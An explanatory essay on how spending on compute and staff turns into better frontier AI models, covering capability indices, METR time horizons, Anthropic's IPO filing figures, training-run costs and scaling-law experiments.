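# How money, computing power and staff turn into better frontier AI models

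## What goes into a frontier model and how capability is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at its date. Well-known examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Few companies build such models because each one costs so much. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the industry in the second quarter of that year from the newsletter Second Thoughts, put the price of developing one at several billion dollars and counted five companies that had been able to pay it. It considered three of the five (Meta, xAI and Google) less successful than their spending would suggest, though it warned against writing Google off. This is one observer's assessment, but spending more clearly doesn't guarantee better results.

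How much better would one of these laboratories' models be in a year if it received ten times the money or ten times the staff tomorrow? Any answer rests on indirect evidence, because nobody can observe the same laboratory over the same year both with and without the extra resources. The answer also depends on what the money buys and on what "better" means.

### From money to a released model

A laboratory starts by buying or renting chips and hiring researchers and engineers. Many of the chips are GPUs, processors that were first sold mainly for video games but also suit the arithmetic of AI training. Chips and staff take time to arrive. The delay between paying for something, such as a data center, and being able to use it is called its lead time.

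A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and it is the unit for measuring a chip's work. "Compute" means computation measured in FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, often a number with 25 or more zeros.

Before training a frontier model, researchers use smaller models to test ideas such as a different network design, a cleaner mix of data or a new training method. The computation used for these experiments and trial runs is called research compute. It excludes the run that makes the released model and the computation used to serve customers. When an experiment succeeds, the laboratory can reach the same capability with less computation. This is a rise in algorithmic efficiency. Experiments also let researchers fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute. Researchers use these formulas to plan the expensive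 final run.

The final training run produces the model that the laboratory releases. The model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Training compute is all the computation used to train one released model, including reinforcement learning.

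Developers can shorten this stage through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gets part of the benefit of the compute already used to build the stronger model, so its own training compute understates the total behind its capability.

The finished model also uses compute each time it answers, which is called inference compute. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, notes that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs, while running one copy takes only a few dozen. Developers can also trade training compute for inference compute. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning, or samples many answers and keeps the best, uses more compute at inference but needs less training for the same performance. Training a small model for longer than usual uses more training compute but reduces the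 inference compute needed for the same performance.

### Effective compute and returns to scale

More chips and better methods both improve a model. Effective compute combines them in one number by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trained its last model with 10^25 FLOP, and trains the next one with 3 times the compute and new methods that are 2 times as efficient. The new model has 3 × 2 = 6 times the effective compute, so it should perform about as well as a model trained with the old methods and 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

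The multiplication assumes that a better method helps equally at every amount of compute, but a method might save far more at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and say they lack the data to test it.

Returns to scale describe how much output grows when all inputs grow by the same factor. If doubling everything more than doubles output, returns are increasing; if it less than doubles output, they are decreasing. Epoch AI works through a case in which they increase. Call training compute T and inference compute I. Twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. Better training also makes each unit of inference compute go further, and Epoch AI supposes that it does so at a steady exchange rate c, which it puts at around 1 with a good deal of uncertainty. Output is then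 proportional to

I × T^c

When c = 1, doubling both kinds of compute gives 2 × 2 = 4 times the output. In practice, one kind can substitute for the other only over a few orders of magnitude.

Output here means the total work that a whole fleet of models does, which is different from how capable the best model is. A company can get increasing returns in output even while each further step in capability costs it more than the last.

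Research depends mainly on people and research compute, and two terms from economics describe how these inputs combine. The elasticity of substitution is how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output. If a laboratory had ten times the researchers but the same chips, many of them would be waiting for their experiments to run. Above 1, the researchers could largely work around the shortage, perhaps by testing ideas on smaller models. The parallelization penalty is the output lost when many people work at once, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. As a result, doubling the staff less than doubles the useful research. If useful research grew with the square root of headcount (an invented relationship, chosen for simplicity), ten times the staff would do only about 3.2 times as much.

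### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Laboratories usually report capability as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A single benchmark goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 (March 2023) solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only 1% of a mock mathematics competition exam. GPT-5 (August 2025) solved 87% of that exam at its medium setting. Neither test could measure the full gap between the two models, because GSM8K was too easy for GPT-5 and the competition exam was too hard for GPT-4.

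The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's overview, into a single score per model. Behind it is one formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of the model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope α sets how sharply scores climb as capability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The index can then rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that enough other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

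The absolute scores are arbitrary because Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The 20-point gap doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does, so phrases like "a big leap" or "exponential improvement" may describe the measure more than the capability. This objection is serious when comparing gains that lie far apart on the scale, but less so when comparing models of about the same level. Developers can also tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, and a single number hides specialization. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding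 benchmark but fell short of them on one that involved images.

The same paper relates capability to training compute, which it writes as F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If we define algorithmic efficiency as A = exp(b/k), the equation becomes C = k × log(F × A), where F × A is effective compute. Because capability on this scale follows the logarithm of effective compute, each equal gain in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor.

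In an invented example, a capability index rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. A laboratory that wants to gain 10 points a year needs 10 times its starting effective compute after one year, 100 times after two and 1,000 times after three. The index rises in a straight line while effective compute grows exponentially. Better methods can supply part of that growth. If efficiency rises by a factor of 2.5 in a year, compute itself has to grow only by a factor of 4.

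### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because it requires an 80% success rate.

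To get it, METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock. It averages the times of the successful attempts, and where it has no reliable timings it falls back on estimates. The AI model attempts the same tasks, normally six times each. METR then fits a curve of this form:

log-odds of success = a − s × log2(task length)

Suppose the fit gives the invented values a = 4.9 and s = 0.7, with length in minutes. The chance of success is 50% when the log-odds are zero, so log2(length) = 4.9 / 0.7 = 7 and the 50% horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes. An 80% chance of success means log-odds of about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is about 32 minutes.

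A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works alone; models are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the model's chance on any particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, more like a new contractor than somebody who knows the codebase.

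Time-horizon estimates are imprecise for the most capable models. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The estimate for the later Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can grade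 is therefore weak evidence of ability on tasks that need judgment. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the time horizon badly overstates what models can do in real research work.

Like the ECI, the time horizon is usually plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. But equal multiples may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

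### Three pairs of questions that people confuse

**Level and rate of growth.** A laboratory that trains one model with ten times the compute gets a one-off jump in capability. To keep improving faster than before, it needs something that acts year after year, such as a research program that finds better methods more quickly. Ten times the money could do either, depending on how it is spent. METR's time horizons measure the rate of growth more reliably than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes humans twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles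 and the growth rate stays the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) distinguishes a one-off jump from a steeper slope by fitting a separate line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

**The average return on past spending can differ from the return on the next dollar.** Suppose again that scores rise by an invented 10 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and that effective compute rises in proportion to spending. A laboratory that goes from $1 billion to $10 billion gains 10 points, or about 1.1 points per additional billion. The next billion adds only about 0.4 points, so an investor who relied on the past average would expect nearly three times the actual gain. The past average can also be too low, if the next dollar relieves a shortage that has been limiting the benefit of everything else.

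Extra money can affect one laboratory and the whole field differently. A company with ten times the money can hire its rivals' best researchers and outbid them for chips, which helps the company at its rivals' expense and may hardly advance the field. But if its discoveries leak out through publications, departing staff and distillation, the field can gain more than the company that paid for them. A laboratory that is behind can also copy methods that the leaders had to discover, so its gain from extra money is a poor guide to what the same money would do at the frontier.

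### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single kind of evidence covers the whole path from a budget to a better model.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending records | What a laboratory paid for, and when | They do not reveal which purchases improved the models |
| Training experiments | What happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed | Most are far smaller than a frontier run |
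| Comparisons of released models | How fast capability rose, and how closely it followed compute | Compute and methods improved together, so dividing the credit takes assumptions |
| Economic estimates | How research output responded to more researchers and more compute | Research output is hard to measure |
| Reports from inside laboratories | What slows researchers down, and how much AI tools help them | Outsiders can rarely check the data |
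| Studies of team size | How output changes with headcount across many projects | AI laboratories may not resemble the teams in the data |
| Comparisons between laboratories | Whether small or late entrants can keep up | There are few laboratories, and they differ in many ways at once |
| Engineering limits on speed | The shortest time in which money can become chips, staff and models | A finished data center does not guarantee a better model |

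Checking is hardest inside the companies. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where it interviewed staff and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. Hardly any outside group has seen so much. But Anthropic had the right to redact what was not public, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

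## Spending records: what laboratories buy with their money

For years outsiders had to estimate a laboratory's spending from leaked documents and executives' remarks. Then, on October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US market regulator. An S-1 is the prospectus that a company must publish before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. An amendment a week later added figures up to the end of September. The document is preliminary, but its figures deserve more trust than leaked projections because securities law punishes false statements to investors.

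### Anthropic's compute bill

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). This spending covers cloud providers' fees, data centers, equipment leases and energy (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026).

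Anthropic runs all its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them between training, research and customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the split from other lines in the accounts. The cost of revenue is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, so it gives an upper limit for that use. Tom's Hardware then allowed for free users and assigned the rest to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

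| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Development accounted for an even larger share of the increase in spending than of total spending. The bill grew by $6.62 billion between the two half-years, and on these estimates about 71% of the increase went to training, research and internal use. About 21% went to serving paying customers, although revenue rose fourteenfold.

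The $5.93 billion covers both research compute and the use of Claude by other Anthropic staff, such as the sales and operations teams. The company's internal use of Claude grew a great deal during 2026. The published figures don't separate this use from experiments, or experiments from final training runs.

Spending can also be a misleading measure of computing power. Anthropic's computing bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, up 382% in a year, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The company had secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. Its computing capacity therefore probably grew less than its spending.

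### Final runs are the smaller part of development

OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best-studied example of a laboratory's development budget. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The reports also listed $1 billion for research compute, one year's share of an expense that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put the actual research spending at $2 billion. Adding the training compute gives a total of $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

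It then estimated what the final runs had cost. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI put its cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, its duration at 90 to 165 days, and the rental price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give:

70,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $400 million

The final training runs in the period cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of R&D compute spending. The other nine-tenths went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work.

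Even at the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The $5 billion is less certain, because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. Such figures can be far off. According to Epoch AI, reporting by The Information in December 2025 implied that Anthropic's expenses that year would be $9.7 billion. The filing's revenue of $4.59 billion and operating loss of $8.06 billion imply expenses of $12.65 billion, although part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a loss. But final runs would make up half of OpenAI's R&D compute only if the true total were $1 billion instead of $5 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the large losses OpenAI was reportedly making.

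Two smaller Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released. They shifted the dates by one quarter because developers pay for a model before they release it.

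| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates for the Chinese companies start from training compute and convert it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of the chip × utilization) × price of chip time

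Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. At 25% utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second needs roughly 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allowed utilization to range from 15% to 35% for most training, which alone changes the cost by a factor of more than two. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its video models. Without them, it falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, but this understates the true share because the total still includes research spending on video.

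Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between jobs and experiments crash and need debugging. If we counted FLOP instead of dollars, final runs would make up a larger share of the total at all three companies. Denain and Wu also expected laboratories behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

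Still, the basic finding held for companies whose budgets differed by a factor of 35. A laboratory that gets more money for development will probably spend much of it on finding better methods and only some of it on a larger final run. Scaling laws can therefore help estimate only part of the return, because they predict the gain from a larger run but not what researchers will discover through experiments.

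### Staff against chips

In 2024, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI and four co-authors estimated the labor cost of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3. They multiplied the number of authors on the paper announcing each model by estimates of average pay and time spent. TIME reported that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost. Author lists are a crude measure of labor, because someone who helped for a month can appear alongside someone who worked on nothing else for two years. Cottier expected the staff share to shrink as laboratories trained with more compute.

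Compute cost Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

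These totals imply that Anthropic spent at most $10.9 billion on staff pay, or 32% of its operating expenses. Operating expenses other than compute came to $15.7 billion. Of that, Anthropic spent $2.1 billion on a donation program and, in the first half of the year, at least $2.7 billion on fees to cloud companies and other partners. The actual share for pay must be lower, because the remaining $10.9 billion also covered advertising, lawyers and the third quarter's partner fees.

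This 32% is not directly comparable with Cottier's 29% to 49%, because his figures cover the development of single models, while Anthropic's expenses include the cost of serving customers. The first-half accounts allow a closer comparison. Subtracting compute and sales costs leaves at most $5.5 billion for pay and everything else, against $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal use. Staff could therefore have been as much as 48% of development cost, but this upper limit is too loose to show whether the share fell.

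Growth rates are more informative. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170% more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Quarterly compute spending rose by 382% over the same year, so compute spending per employee grew by a factor of about 1.8, to nearly $1.9 million a quarter. The wage bill could have kept pace with compute spending only if average pay had also risen by about 80%. I wouldn't rule that out, because Anthropic pays partly in stock and its valuation has soared, but staff's share of spending probably fell.

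Spending on staff and spending on compute are also becoming harder to tell apart. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that in April 2026 the value of Claude's use inside Anthropic first exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay. Anthropic valued this use at the prices it charges customers. The computation cost far less, since serving models took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. But Anthropic was short of capacity, so customer prices are a fair guide to the sales it gave up by using the chips itself.

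### A worked example: the price of DeepSeek-V3

The gap between a final run and a development budget explains one of the most misread numbers in the industry. In December 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model called V3 and gave the cost of training it as under $6 million. Its technical report counted 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

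2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek said that this figure left out earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of serving the model.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large the missing costs were, but the shares from other companies give a rough idea. If the final run was between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, the full compute cost was between $25 million and $58 million. Adding staff at 29% to 49% of development cost, as Cottier and his co-authors found, brings the total to between $35 million and $114 million. DeepSeek's shares could fall outside these ranges, but the advertised cost was plausibly a sixth of the development cost or less.

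DeepSeek's $5.6 million should be compared with the roughly $400 million that OpenAI paid for GPT-4.5's final run. OpenAI's figure is still about 70 times larger, though the two models differed in size and ability. OpenAI's whole R&D compute budget of $5 billion is about 900 times DeepSeek's figure, but most of that difference comes from comparing one run with a year of research.

### How fast the spending grows

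Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year and OpenAI's has roughly tripled, according to a November 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. It spent $7.3 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the newsletter thezvi, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

OpenAI started from a higher base. According to Epoch AI, its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked copy of OpenAI's 2025 accounts, in which total costs were $34 billion and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. That roughly matches the $17 billion figure, though some of the money paid to Microsoft may not have been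 for compute. OpenAI's data center capacity also roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, so higher prices can't explain the rise in spending.

Spending is less clear at Google and Meta, which run frontier laboratories inside much larger businesses. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips in late 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

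The cost of individual training runs has risen more slowly than these budgets. Cottier's team found that the largest runs had become two to three times as expensive each year since 2016, and Epoch AI puts the increase at 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI spreads the purchase price of the hardware over the time a run uses it. About half the money goes to GPUs and the rest to other hardware and energy.

Google's translation system GNMT cost about $200,000 to train in 2016. About eight years later, GPT-4.5 cost roughly $400 million, or 2,000 times as much. That is growth of around 2.5 times a year, which is close to the trend. The two figures were calculated differently, however, because the one for GPT-4.5 uses rental prices.

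Training compute has grown faster than its cost, because each dollar buys more computation as chips and software improve. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010.

These estimates don't cover the leading models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's accounts can't fill the gap for its own models, because they don't separate training from research. Two rough calculations suggest the scale:

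- Extending the 2.4-fold trend for two years from GPT-4.5's training in 2024 gives about $2.3 billion for one of the largest runs in 2026.
- If final runs took the same 9.6% to 22.6% of development compute at Anthropic as at OpenAI and MiniMax, all of Anthropic's final runs in the first half of 2026 cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion.

The second calculation is especially uncertain because Anthropic's $5.93 billion includes internal use. Neither calculation can replace a published figure, so later comparisons of how capability changes with training compute have to rely mostly on older models.

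### Purchases and results

Anthropic's filing contains one measure of return, revenue per dollar of compute. It rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. This ratio measures how well Anthropic sells its compute, and only indirectly whether its models improved. Revenue can also rise because customers discover a product, the company raises its prices, or a rival does badly. In addition, much of the cost of the compute behind a new model is recorded before the model earns anything.

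How Anthropic divided its chips reveals more about what its managers believe. Customers wanted more than the company could supply, and in the first half of 2026 they paid nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving them, though an additional dollar spent on serving would presumably have earned less, and resellers would have taken a share. Anthropic still kept about two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use. It evidently expected better models to be worth more than the sales it was turning away.

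That expectation may be right, but the accounts can't confirm it. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on development compute outside its final runs. That total counts each experiment at the cost of the chips it used, whether it produced a better training method or led nowhere.

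## Training experiments: what more compute buys

Unlike a laboratory's accounts, training experiments can separate the effect of compute from the effect of researchers' ideas, at least on a small scale, because researchers can change the compute and keep the methods fixed.

### How researchers measure a scaling law

The usual measure is loss, the error that training reduces. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means p was typically about e^−2, or 14%. Even a perfect model would have some loss because text is partly unpredictable.

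A training run's compute depends mostly on two choices, the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training tokens D. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the compute C is roughly 6 × N × D.

To measure a scaling law, researchers train many small models with different values of N and D, record the final losses and fit a curve. They then extend the curve to predict a larger model's loss, and they can test the prediction by training that model.

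Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, loss followed a power law, with K as a constant:

L = (K / C)^0.050

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11% (10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89). Taken literally, the formula would eventually bring the loss to zero, but Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the real curve must flatten before then.

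Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. More compute can lower only these last two terms, which together make up the reducible loss.

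### Dividing compute between model size and data

The two teams gave very different advice on how to use more compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that as compute (C) increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase in compute.

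"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice to train smaller models on more data by comparing a new model, Chinchilla, with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a wide range of tests, scored more than 7 points higher on the multi-subject exam MMLU, and was cheaper to run because it was smaller. Laboratories had been training models that were too large for their data, and correcting this improved results without a larger budget.

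Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier law's large error to small models and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the earlier result and corrected its possible causes. They traced the gap to uncounted computation in the model's last layer, the length of the warmup period at the start of training, and optimizer settings that needed adjusting for each model size. They found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential.

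In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) generated artificial results from the Chinchilla formula, limited them to the small sizes that Kaplan's team had used, and left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. They got an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. Embeddings make up much of a tiny model and little of a large one, so leaving them out distorts the trend at small sizes. Such seemingly harmless details in small experiments had misdirected spending on large runs.

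The Chinchilla formula needed a correction too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) lacked the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. The formula fitted these points badly. It also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the Chinchilla team's other two methods supported that ratio.

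The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded its exponents too much, and its confidence interval was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refit restored the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, and the advice to increase model size and data about equally still held. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered the data from the chart independently and found an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one.

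### What ten times the compute buys

When a laboratory divides its compute in the best way, the Chinchilla formula reduces to a simple rule:

reducible loss ∝ C^−γ, where γ = αβ / (α + β)

With the 2022 exponents, γ = (0.339 × 0.285) / (0.339 + 0.285) = 0.155. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^−0.155 = 0.70.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
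| Exponent for model size, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for compute, γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Fall in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

The refit has a steeper curve but a higher floor, so less loss is left to remove. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, it gives a total loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss to 0.104 and the total to 1.921, which raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%. If GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million, a run ten times as large would cost about $4 billion at the same prices.

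Other experiments have found smaller falls than 30% or 34% per tenfold increase in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a compute exponent of 0.093 on their own small models, and they report that Porian's team had found 0.092 to 0.106. Those exponents mean a fall of only 19% to 22%. The teams used different text and different ways of splitting it into tokens, and both affect the curve. A laboratory therefore has to measure its own curve before it can say what a larger run is worth.

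### From loss to useful work

A 0.05 fall in loss may matter a great deal for long tasks, because small errors accumulate, even though the figure itself means little to a customer. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, it completes the task 36% of the time at 95% reliability per step and 67% of the time at 98%. In this invented example, a modest improvement in each step nearly doubles the number of completed tasks. The same improvement would hardly show on easy questions that the model already answers correctly.

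Such effects are hard to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing experiments and found that task scores closely followed a simple scaling trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks rises with training compute in a way researchers can predict if they fit accuracy directly to compute, instead of first predicting loss and then using it to predict accuracy. Scores on some benchmarks evidently scale predictably, but it is risky to assume that scores on a new one will.

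According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds closely to capability across changes in model size, design and even tokenization, as long as the training data stays the same. But laboratories keep changing their data, because better data is one of the main ways to improve a model. Two models trained on different data can have the same loss but differ in ability, so loss is a better guide for planning one run than for comparing laboratories.

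Benchmark scores can still exaggerate practical value. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to grade AI-written solutions to real software problems. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. More compute could therefore raise the score a good deal but produce a smaller gain in usable code.

### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

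The Chinchilla formula covers only text prediction, the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning needs a different curve because its usual measure is the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find one:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

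R is the success rate on problems kept out of training, R0 is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially solves 30% of the problems, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point of 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, with B = 1. It solves 57.3% at 20,000 hours and 59.7% at 200,000 hours. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 12.3 percentage points, and the second adds 2.4. A laboratory whose model is near its ceiling therefore gains little from more compute, even if earlier increases helped a lot.

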